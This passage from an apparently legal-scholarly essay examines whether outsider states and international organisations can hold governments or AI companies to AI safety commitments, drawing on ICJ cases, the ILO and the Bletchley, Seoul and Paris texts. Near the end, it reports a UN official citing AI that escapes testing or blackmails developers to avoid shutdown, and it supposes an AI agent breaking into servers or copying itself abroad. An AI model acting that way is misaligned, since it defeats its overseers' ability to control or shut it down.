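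The dispute ended with a change of policy in Moscow. In January 1989 the participants agreed in Vienna to answer one another's requests for information on human rights. On 3 October 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup against Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev, they adopted the Moscow Document. It declares that their commitments on human rights and democracy are "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States" and are not exclusively internal affairs. The participants also set up a procedure for sending experts to a country without its consent. Seventeen states used it in September 2020 to obtain a report on repression in Belarus, whose government refused to cooperate.

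A state may therefore be called to account for a promise that it never made legally binding. It cannot answer C by saying that nobody may raise a commitment that is only political. But the statement in the Moscow Document covers only participating states, and each of them had received the promises it complained about, which C has not. Japan or Brazil could not cite the document as a participant, though nothing in it forbids them to criticise.

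Governments that make AI declarations would give up little by copying the Moscow sentence, since it creates no claim for compensation and no access to a court. They could also declare that their safety commitments are a legitimate concern of every state, including those that did not join the declaration. A government that later told C the matter was none of its concern would then contradict its own declaration.

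### When protest becomes intervention

The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, tried to settle the question for human rights in a resolution adopted at Santiago de Compostela in September 1989. The resolution treats diplomatic representations and purely verbal expressions of concern or disapproval about human rights violations as "lawful in all circumstances". Other states may also take economic measures, but they should normally first ask the violating state to stop, keep the measures proportionate, and consider the effect on ordinary people there.

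The resolution is not law, though leading specialists wrote it. They started from the premise that respect for human rights is an obligation erga omnes, and nobody has established that a cap on computing power is one too. C can rely on the resolution's conclusion only if verbal protest is harmless whatever its subject.

The reason for this view comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. A note that asks A to halt a training run is not coercive, so C does not need to show that A has lost its freedom to decide. The note is lawful even if A is right that the cap is purely a matter between A and B.

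The legal limits on a protest can depend on who makes it. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, diplomats must not interfere in the internal affairs of the country where they serve. If C's ambassador campaigned in A's elections for candidates who favoured stricter AI rules, she might breach that duty, and A could expel her without giving a reason. C's foreign minister could criticise the training run from his own capital without raising that problem.

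C can go beyond words and use retorsion. The Commission's examples include withdrawing voluntary aid, limiting diplomatic contact and imposing embargoes of various kinds. The Nicaragua case shows how a treaty can make such measures unlawful. The United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in 1985. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it found that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty in which the two countries had guaranteed each other freedom of commerce.

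C would therefore have to read its trade agreements with A before acting. If no agreement covers these measures, C could bar A's models from public contracts, stop joint research, or refuse to sell A advanced chips. A ban on ordinary imports is riskier if both belong to the World Trade Organization, because members have promised each other access to their markets. C might invoke the exception for essential security interests, but trade panels have held that they may review its use.

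Many governments think the Court was too lenient towards economic pressure. A 1970 General Assembly declaration condemns economic measures that coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights, and the Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992. If C made a component that A's data centres could not do without, and withheld it until A gave up frontier AI altogether, that would look much more like coercion than a protest does. The first element would then matter, and A could say that it was still free to decide as far as C was concerned. C would have a stronger case if it asked only for the restraint that A had already promised to B.

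### A demand without a right

A sceptic will say that this view gives C nothing that deserves to be called standing. If A owes C no duty, A does C no wrong by ignoring the note. C's "demand" is then only pressure, and pressure depends on power. Russia could disregard Britain, France and Austria together in 1863, so it is hard to see why a leading AI state would listen to a small country. The view may even favour the strong, because a large economy can back its protest with retorsion while a poor country that depends on A's aid cannot.

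Much of this objection is correct. A protest without a legal right creates no obligation for A, and a lawyer advising C should not pretend otherwise. But the objection shows only that C has no claim, not that C acts unlawfully or improperly by protesting. Governments lawfully press one another over tariffs and fishing every day. C's protest also relies on a standard that A itself accepted. A can reject C's opinion about safe AI more easily than it can explain why it broke its commitment to stay under 10^27 operations.

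Protest can also have legal effects. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, Thailand lost a border temple to Cambodia largely because it had failed for decades to object to a French map. A state can lose a right by staying silent, so C has reason to object if it might have a right of its own, such as a right not to suffer serious harm from activities in A. By protesting, C also informs A of the danger, which makes it harder for A to plead ignorance if the model later causes damage in C.

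If many governments protested against concealed training runs, their notes could contribute to a customary rule, but only if they described the conduct as unlawful for every state. Hay's appeal to "principles of international law" would have counted towards such a rule, whereas a note expressing only concern would not. C can choose either wording, but the legal one is more ambitious and easier for A to contest.

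### What C can write to A

C can send A a note that identifies the training run, points out that it exceeded the cap A had agreed with B, and describes the danger to C. It can ask A to halt further runs of that size and explain what happened. It can also publish the note, raise the matter at an AI summit, and ask other outsiders to sign a joint statement, as the NATO allies did. C should check its evidence first, because A will dispute the facts before it disputes C's right to speak.

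Like Hay, C can also write to a party. B has the legal rights that C lacks, but it may not know about the run, since A never reported it. A letter giving B the evidence could therefore do more than a protest to A, if B is willing to use it.

If A does not respond, C can turn to retorsion. But under this view, C is not entitled to compensation, an inspection of A's data centre, or the incident report that A owed B.

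In the variant without a treaty, C, like B, may also tell the company publicly that it has exceeded its own limit and ask A to regulate it.

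## What international organisations may demand

A non-party state can protest to a party to an AI safety commitment, but the party owes it no reply. An international organisation to which the party belongs may be better placed to demand compliance. On one view, an organisation that never joined a commitment may still demand that a state keep it if the organisation's members have given it that task. Its mandate gives it this right and also limits what it may demand.

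### A killing in Jerusalem

On 17 September 1948 members of Lehi, a Jewish underground group, shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat who was mediating for the United Nations between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The General Assembly wanted to know whether the UN could itself claim reparation from a state responsible for harm to a UN agent. It was unclear whether an organisation could make legal claims at all, and Israel, the obvious respondent, was not yet a UN member.

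The International Court of Justice answered the Assembly in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion. The Charter did not settle the point, so the judges reasoned from the functions that the members had given the UN. They concluded that the UN could not carry out those functions if every claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices", so the members must have given it the capacity to bring the claims that its functions require. The judges defined making a claim to include protesting, asking for an enquiry and negotiating, as well as going to a court where the rules allow.

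The Court reasoned that a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions. An organisation may also have implied powers if it could not perform its duties without them. On this basis the Court held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim.

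The UN could bring its claim even though Israel was not then a member. The judges held that the fifty states that had founded the UN, the great majority of those then existing, could create a body with "objective international personality". A non-member could not answer a claim by saying that the UN did not exist as far as it was concerned. In 1950 Israel paid the $54,628 the UN had asked for.

A small organisation is less certain to have the same standing towards outsiders, because the judges relied on the number of founders, which was fifty. The International Law Commission reads the Court's remarks generously, as suggesting that any organisation with legal personality has that standing towards everyone. If A and B alone set up a joint AI secretariat, other governments could still cite the Court's reliance on fifty founders to argue that two are too few.

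The opinion also kept the ordinary rule that only the party to whom a state owes an obligation can claim for its breach, and this limit matters more for AI. The UN could claim over Bernadotte because states had promised the UN itself that they would help and protect its agents. If a state had only broken its general duties on the treatment of foreigners, the claim would normally belong to the victim's own country.

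The UN's capacity to make claims therefore does not give it a right to demand that A keep to the cap on training runs, which A promised only to B. The UN would have that right if A had made the promise to it. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ similarly said that only the Organization of American States could monitor a pledge made to that organisation. The UN might also have a claim if the AI agent had broken into a UN agency's servers, because a 1946 convention requires members to treat the UN's archives as inviolable. The UN would still have to show that A, and not only the company, was responsible for the break-in.

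### A claim that no article covers

If a state breaches a duty owed to every state, such as a customary duty to prevent serious harm across borders, any other state can make a claim. It is unclear whether the UN could, because the International Law Commission has never written a rule on claims by organisations against states. Its 2001 articles deal with claims by states against states, and its 2011 articles deal mainly with wrongs committed by organisations. Article 49(3) of the 2011 articles lets an uninjured organisation make a claim against another organisation over a duty owed to the international community as a whole, provided that protecting the interest behind the duty is among the claimant's functions.

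Neither set of articles covers an organisation's claim against a state. The International Law Commission acknowledges this in its 2011 commentary and suggests that the 2001 articles may apply by analogy. The analogy is sensible, since it would be odd if the World Health Organization (WHO) could accuse another organisation of endangering everyone's health but could not accuse a government of the same thing. It is still only an analogy, and neither set of articles is a treaty. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) took note of the later set without turning it into a convention.

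Practice provides limited evidence of what international organisations may demand. The Commission's main examples come from the European Union, which condemned human rights violations in Burma in 2000 and violence against civilians in Libya in 2011, both states outside the Union. But the Commission could not tell whether the EU was making a claim of its own or speaking for its members jointly. When organisations act against their own members, they usually rely on their own rules, so those cases are little evidence of a general right. Most scholars who have written about the EU think it can make claims of its own, though Paolo Palchetti argues that it only exercises rights that belong to its member states.

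The best precedent involves the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep seabed mining beyond national waters by companies that states sponsor. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal found that the Authority may claim compensation for breaches there. No clause expressly gave the Authority that right, but the chamber found it implicit in a provision under which the Authority acts on behalf of mankind. If states founded an AI agency with a similar phrase in its charter, the agency could argue that it had the same right.

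The restriction to an organisation's functions was deliberate. Argentina, Japan, Russia and several other governments asked for it, while Belgium and Malaysia were among those that seemed to want a wider right. The Commission added that an organisation needs no specific mandate to protect the international community's interest if the subject falls within its functions. For AI, that would give the UN, which deals with both peace and human rights, a stronger claim to standing than a technical body such as the International Telecommunication Union.

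### Complaints about conventions a state never joined

Organisations have often acted without such a legal claim. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that governments run together with employers and workers, set up a Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951 to examine complaints about violations of trade union rights. Under the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021), a complaint is admissible "whether or not the country concerned has ratified the freedom of association Conventions". Governments may submit complaints, and so may unions and employers' groups with a sufficient connection to the matter.

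The ILO justifies this by its constitution, under which member states gave it the task of promoting freedom of association. It argues that the subject is therefore no longer theirs alone, and that the committee does not interfere in internal affairs by examining it. This answers the sovereignty objection well, because the state under examination has itself accepted the constitution. On this reasoning, a state that rejects the detailed rules in the conventions is still answerable for the principle behind them.

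Neither China nor the United States, the two leading AI powers, has ratified the main conventions on trade union rights, but the International Labour Organization's Committee on Freedom of Association has examined complaints against both. *Complaints Regarding Freedom of Association*, a guide from FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, counts six against China, all filed by the same international confederation of unions. In 1991 the committee took up a complaint from the American union federation, the AFL-CIO, about employers who permanently replace workers on strike. It found that this practice, which American law still permits, put the right to strike at risk.

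The committee's working methods would suit AI well. It does not wait for national courts to finish with a case, although it may pause if a ruling would help. Nationals of the accused state take no part in deciding the case. The committee also comments on draft laws, so governments can change them before passing them. A similar body for AI could comment on a training run while it was still being planned. The committee avoids condemning governments. Its usual sanction is to recommend that the ILO's Governing Body draw a government's attention to a problem and invite it to act.

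This authority covers only member states. If the accused state belongs to the UN but not to the ILO, the complaint can go to the ILO's investigating commission only with that state's consent. This is consistent with the Bernadotte opinion. Israel could not deny that the UN existed, but nobody suggested that it had to submit to a procedure under a constitution it had not accepted. The larger difficulty for C is that no worldwide organisation's constitution includes AI safety as the ILO's includes freedom of association.

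### A review that includes pledges

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, comes closer to covering voluntary commitments. Its Universal Periodic Review examines the record of every UN member about once every five years. The Council's 2007 rules base the review on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties that the state has joined, and the state's voluntary pledges, expressly including those it made when standing for election to the Council.

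Any UN member can question the state under review and make recommendations, so C would not need to show that A had made the pledge to C. If A had promised during its campaign for a seat on the Council to put frontier developers under independent supervision, C could ask at the review what A had done to keep that promise. A would find it hard to object that voluntary pledges fall outside the Council's remit.

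The review does not turn a pledge into a legal duty, and the state may "note" a recommendation instead of accepting it. Delegations often get little more than a minute to speak. C would also have to connect the training run with human rights, which is easier if the model helps a government spy on its citizens than if the run breaches a computing limit. Attendance also depends on goodwill. Israel missed its session in January 2013 before returning later that year, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

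### Apartheid before the General Assembly

The longest UN dispute over the domestic jurisdiction objection involved South Africa. In 1946 India complained to the General Assembly about South African laws that discriminated against people of Indian origin. South Africa cited Article 2(7) of the Charter and proposed that the ICJ decide whether the matter was domestic. The Assembly refused and resolved that South Africa should treat this group in line with its agreements with India and the relevant parts of the Charter.

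India had a link to the victims and agreements to rely on, but most of the thirteen Asian and Arab states that placed apartheid as a whole on the General Assembly's agenda in 1952 had neither. The Assembly set up a commission to study the question, and South Africa refused to cooperate with it.

The Assembly's majority argued that Article 2(7) did not apply, first because an assembly that can only discuss and recommend does not "intervene". Second, South Africa had pledged in Articles 55 and 56 of the Charter to work with the UN for human rights without distinction of race, so its racial laws were no longer essentially domestic. The second argument resembles the Permanent Court's reasoning in 1923 about the French nationality decrees. South Africa replied that the Charter did not define those rights, and that the Charter's founders had never meant to open every country's social legislation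 to debate. The reply was not absurd in 1946, when racial segregation was still law in much of the United States and European powers ruled most of Africa.

Britain supported South Africa's legal position for years. It changed its vote in April 1961, about a year after police killed 69 people at Sharpeville, but its delegate called apartheid *sui generis*, an exceptional case, because Britain did not want to concede that the Assembly could take up any internal matter it liked.

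A could quote that reservation, since the Charter contains no article on AI. But South Africa was arguing about how it treated people within its own borders. A model that can damage computer networks in other countries is much harder to describe as essentially domestic, and that point alone might get C a debate.

A debate may achieve little for a long time. In 1962 the UN General Assembly asked members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa and boycott its goods, but the country's main trading partners ignored the request. The Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo only in 1977, and black South Africans could not vote in a national election until 1994.

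### Bringing the matter to the UN

C is almost certainly one of the UN's 193 members. Under Article 35(1) of the Charter, any member may bring a dispute that might endanger peace to the Security Council or the General Assembly, even if that member is not involved in the dispute. C could therefore raise the dispute between A and B.

Under Article 35(2), a non-member may bring only a dispute to which it is a party, and it must first accept the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. A non-member in C's position should therefore write to A with a specific demand and wait for a refusal, because otherwise there may be no dispute to bring.

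Hyderabad, a princely state that had joined neither India nor Pakistan, used this article in August 1948. India objected that Hyderabad was not a state. The Security Council took up the matter on 16 September, three days after Indian troops entered Hyderabad, which surrendered almost at once. The Council never decided whether Hyderabad had been entitled to appeal. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it would face the same objection today.

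Nine votes are enough to put a subject on the Security Council's agenda, and the veto does not apply to that step. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to order either of them to stop a training run. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

### Advisory opinions

C cannot take A to the ICJ without A's consent, and the UN cannot sue A there at all because it is not a state. However, Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Advisory proceedings have no respondent, so they do not require any state's consent.

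The Permanent Court declined in 1923 to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, because Russia was outside the League and refused to take part. The ICJ departed from that approach in 1950, when the General Assembly asked about the procedure for settling disputes in the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Other governments had accused the three countries of violating human rights. None of them was a UN member and all objected, but the judges answered most of the questions, reasoning that an advisory opinion binds no one and that the Court owed the Assembly an answer.

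An unwilling state still has some protection. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the Court accepted that it might refuse to answer a question if answering would circumvent the rule that states need not submit their disputes to judges without their consent. It has never refused for that reason. In 2018 Britain argued that a question about the Chagos Archipelago was really about its territorial dispute with Mauritius. The Court replied in 2019 that the Assembly had asked about decolonisation, a subject within the UN's own work, and advised that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty to Mauritius.

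The South West Africa dispute shows how much an organisation can gain by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion. After Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case against South Africa in 1966, the General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over the territory at an end. The Security Council then asked the ICJ about the legal consequences. In 1971 the judges advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was there illegally and had to leave. The UN thus obtained a finding on South Africa's rule that the two states had been unable to get, although South Africa held the territory until 1990.

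Specialised agencies may ask the ICJ for advisory opinions only on matters within their own activities. The only request the ICJ has refused came from one of these agencies, the WHO, which asked whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. In 1996 the judges held that the question was outside the WHO's work, because the agency deals with the health effects of weapons whether or not their use is legal. The International Law Commission quotes the judges as saying that organisations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence". The General Assembly had asked a similar question and received an answer. A request about frontier AI from the International Telecommunication Union or UNESCO could fail for the same reason the WHO's did.

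An agency's request to the Court is less open to challenge when it concerns the agency's own conventions. The ILO (2023) asked the Court whether its 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. An ILO committee of experts had found such a right in the text, and employers had disputed that reading for years. The workers' group in the ILO's Governing Body also wanted to ask whether the committee had the power to interpret the convention this way, but the Governing Body left that question out. A future AI inspectorate could expect similar disputes whenever it interpreted a treaty as requiring more than some members thought they had agreed to.

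The Court has often used advisory opinions to identify duties owed to every state. Asada lists the opinions on Israel's wall in the West Bank in 2004, on Chagos in 2019 and on the occupied Palestinian territory in 2024, and the climate opinion followed in 2025. C has no recognised customary duty covering frontier AI to invoke, and an opinion could supply one. Asking what states must do to prevent AI on their territory from harming other countries would serve the Assembly better than asking whether A broke its treaty with B. The general question looks less like a lawsuit presented as a request for advice, and the judges could answer it without access to A's training logs.

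The request could also end up helping A. When the Court answered the Assembly on nuclear weapons in 1996, the judges split seven to seven on the main point, and the president's casting vote decided it. They could not say whether a state might lawfully use such weapons if its survival were at stake. If an opinion on AI were equally uncertain, A could claim that the Court had looked for a prohibition and found none.

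States can agree in advance to treat an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) as binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities provides for this in disputes between the UN and a member, because the UN cannot sue a member at the ICJ. The UN used the clause against Malaysia, whose courts had allowed companies to sue a UN human rights expert over remarks in an interview. In 1999 the ICJ found by fourteen votes to one that the expert was immune.

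### What UN bodies have asked for on AI

The most far-reaching recent demand came from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He called on countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on things that AI must never be allowed to do. He also wanted independent verification instead of companies' own reports. He described a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful".

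The General Assembly created Türk's post in 1993 to promote and protect human rights, including by talking to governments. That mandate gave him enough authority to make the speech, but he was asking for new rules, not accusing a state of breaking an existing one, and neither he nor the Council can bind anyone. He also named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and said his office intended to deal with companies directly. Doing so could help with company pledges, where no state has made a promise.

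The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has taken a similar position. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, backed by 22 political leaders, calling for control of frontier models. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed it and urged member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a system crossed an agreed threshold. He too was encouraging states to create powers that the UN does not have. Under Article 99 of the Charter, he could go further and bring a dangerous AI development to the Security Council himself if he thought it might threaten peace.

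In March 2024 the Assembly also called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The United States drafted the resolution, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China, and passed without a vote. It is a recommendation and does not cover military uses, but A would find it awkward to disown a text it had supported.

In August 2025 the Assembly also created a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to The Next Web, the panel has said in a preliminary report that AI is advancing faster than the understanding needed to govern it. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither can open an inquiry into a training run or order a government to halt one.

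The United States objects to much of this, arguing that the UN has no such mandate. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach. This objection to the panel is weak, because the Charter lets the Assembly discuss and study almost any international problem. It would be much stronger against a UN body that tried to give orders to American companies.

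China voted for the panel, and its officials regularly call the UN the main channel for governing AI. In 2025 it proposed a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But China also insists on national sovereignty, and supporting a forum commits it to much less than accepting supervision would. China, the United States, Britain and France did not sign the September statement.

### The training run before the United Nations

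C could use these institutions even if it had no rights under the treaty between A and B. It could ask the General Assembly to debate the run and to recommend that A explain it. It could question A when A's turn came in the Universal Periodic Review, or gather support for a request to the ICJ. A poor country that would hesitate to confront A alone may find this safer, because A would have no single government to punish for a resolution that a hundred states had voted for.

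No existing UN body had a right to demand the incident report, because A owed it to B. A and B could change that by naming a UN body as a recipient. The body could then claim the report even if B lost interest, and C, as a member, could press it to do so. However, the International Law Commission notes that when a wrong injures both an organisation and its members, the organisation's rules may reserve the claim to one or the other. If an AI body had the sole right to complain, C might lose the freedom to make its own claim, and would depend on how the other members voted.

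If there is no treaty and the company has only broken its own pledge, the ILO committee is a useful model. When a complaint concerns a private employer, the committee asks whether the government has secured trade union rights on its territory. An AI body with a comparable mandate could likewise ask what A had done to control the company.

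## Whether voluntary AI safety commitments bind anyone towards outsiders

The last variant of the three-state example, with no treaty and only a company's public pledge, is close to the real position. No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models, so a government that wants an AI safety promise kept must usually rely on a voluntary commitment, which its makers did not intend to be legally binding. None of the main commitments seems to give an outsider a legal claim. Outsiders have still relied on them, sometimes successfully, and they also have two routes that do not depend on the pledge.

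### Bletchley, Seoul and what followed

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, in England, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The participants "resolve to work together" on trustworthy AI and to support a network of safety researchers. They say that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but that the participants' own policies "may differ based on national circumstances". They did not address the text to anyone in particular or disclaim legal force. They had little need for a disclaimer, since it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly break the declaration.

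The companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen in May 2024 and four later, went much further. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, including the thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But the signatories called the commitments voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

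The Seoul signatories said they would share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", and the only governments they named were their own. A foreign government can count only on what the signatories publish, including an account of how, "if at all", outside bodies take part in the risk assessment.

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework, which suggests that several of the twenty signatories had missed their own deadline. By then the summits were also focusing less on safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the February 2025 meeting in Paris with the tight focus on safety at Bletchley and Seoul. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder. The closing text, *Statement on Inclusive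 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), lists six priorities, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second.

The United States and Britain declined to sign even the Paris AI summit declaration, as eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration* reports. Britain had hosted the Bletchley AI summit fifteen months earlier, but a spokesperson said it would join only initiatives in its national interest. Neither government had to withdraw from anything or give notice, because neither had bound itself to continue taking part.

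### The texts of late 2026

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Almost all of them are heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers, who can bind their states by a declaration, but they did not do so here. They "call for" companies to test models before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution. They come closest to stating a duty when they say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they do not say who must ensure it. As the Hindustan Times pointed out, they also left open what level of capability should trigger international action. If Finland concealed a serious incident, an outsider could accuse it of inconsistency but not of breaking a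 promise.

Eight days later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main provisions. Under these, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The operative words are "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

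The signatories said the controls would give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, so a foreign government is at best part of the public. They were fairly specific about structure but vague about results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they named no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would matter to C if an AI agent had entered its network.

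The signatories did not mean to create law. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which suggests they did not think the steps were law already. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation.

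Trump's signature complicates this, because a president can bind his country. But the signatories assigned all the work to the companies and none to the United States. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that a week before he signed, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That speech makes it very hard to read the accord as an American promise to other countries.

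The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the only one of these texts in which both governments and companies make commitments. It is not entirely clear who signed it. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office named six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Canadian list omits Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times. Even so, a government that wants to hold Japan to the declaration should first ask Japan whether it signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches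 to overseeing models.

Press accounts can also make the promises sound firmer than they are. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. In the declaration, they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that do so. The signatories did not disclaim legal force, but Global News called the declaration non-binding, and the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

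The ten "Dumfries House Principles", which nobody signed, carry the most open disclaimer of regulatory intent. On 4 December King Charles III received executives from several AI companies at Buckingham Palace to launch the principles, which the companies had helped to draft. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that published them, said the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The same report says that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. States normally ratify treaties, so if Burnham means "ratify" literally, the agreement could be the first in this series to create legal duties.

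### Two sentences from Paris

The Paris Declaration is the best candidate for a binding promise, so its wording is worth checking against the International Law Commission's test for unilateral declarations. The test requires authority, publicity, clear terms and, above all, an intention to be bound.

In the strongest sentence that covers governments, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Heads of state and government signed and published the document, which supports reading the commitment as binding, but its terms give much weaker support. The subject of the sentence is "we", meaning all the signatories, so it does not separate what France must do from what Microsoft must do. Each country also chooses its own standards, and a government that has set or recognised none has nothing to enforce.

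The sentence almost certainly creates no legal obligation. C's best argument that the participants intended to be bound would be the word "commit", which is firmer than the willingness to talk that failed to bind Chile. C could also cite the host, President Emmanuel Macron of France, who wrote that the meeting had "secured commitments from everyone" (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). But Macron was describing what the participants had agreed and, unlike a predecessor on nuclear tests, gave no separate undertaking for France. The Dutch government published the text as a "diplomatic statement". If the nine governments had wanted to bind themselves, they could have concluded a treaty, and they would not have needed nine companies to sign it.

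In a later, more precise promise, policy makers commit to offer whistleblowers secure channels for reporting systemic risks. The governments are promising only their own action, and anyone could check whether they have taken it. C would still gain little, because the promise is meant to benefit employees and others who want to raise concerns.

The developers' sentence is clearer than either. They promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which must also work while a model is still in training. An inspector could check whether a company had such a mechanism. But the promise fails the test at the first step, because the Commission's principles apply only to declarations by states, so a company cannot create an obligation under them. The promise also leaves out the accident that a foreign government may fear most. If an agent has copied itself onto servers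 in another country, the developer can say that those operations are no longer within its control.

### Why the pledge is not the home state's

C may reply that A's government took part when the company made the promise. Britain made a similar argument against Iran. In 1933, after the League of Nations took up a dispute between the two governments over an earlier oil concession, Iran signed a new one with a British company. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain went to the International Court of Justice and argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. In 1952 the court held that it was only a contract, because Britain was not a party to it and it did not govern relations between the two states. By the same reasoning, a government that signs the same document as a company does not acquire the company's obligations towards other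 states.

International law sometimes treats private conduct as a state's own. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, this happens if the state has legally empowered a company to exercise public authority, if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. It is not enough that the company has its headquarters or pays tax in the country.

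The standard example of adoption is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. The ICJ found that the original attack was not Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. But once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided that it should continue, the court treated it as Iran's conduct. The Commission's commentary distinguishes adoption from mere support. Trump supported the companies' accord, but he did not say that the United States would carry it out.

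Even if these rules applied, they would not help C, because they determine whose conduct it was and do not create an obligation. Suppose A's defence ministry ordered the company to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. The run would be A's own act, but only the company had promised to stay below 10^27, so A would not break a promise by exceeding that figure. C would need to rely on some other duty that A owed it.

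A could change this by making its own promise. For example, its president could declare to other governments that A will hold the company to its limit. A general statement of pride in the company's safety policy would not be enough.

A could also put the pledge into its own law. That would give its regulator the power to stop a run, which may matter more in practice than any claim by C. The law would not in itself create an obligation towards C, and A's parliament could repeal it. Other states are in a stronger position when a government combines a law with an assurance to them. In 1999 a World Trade Organization panel examined an American statute that seemed to allow trade sanctions before the organisation had ruled on a dispute. The United States assured the panel that it would not use the statute that way, and pointed to an official statement it had given Congress. The panel relied on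 those assurances in rejecting the European complaint, and warned that its finding would no longer stand if the United States abandoned them.

### Outsiders who asked anyway

At Bletchley, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Most of the companies were American, so Britain was relying on a promise from developers it did not regulate. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to this access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Britain had no legal claim to the access but kept asking for it. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release.

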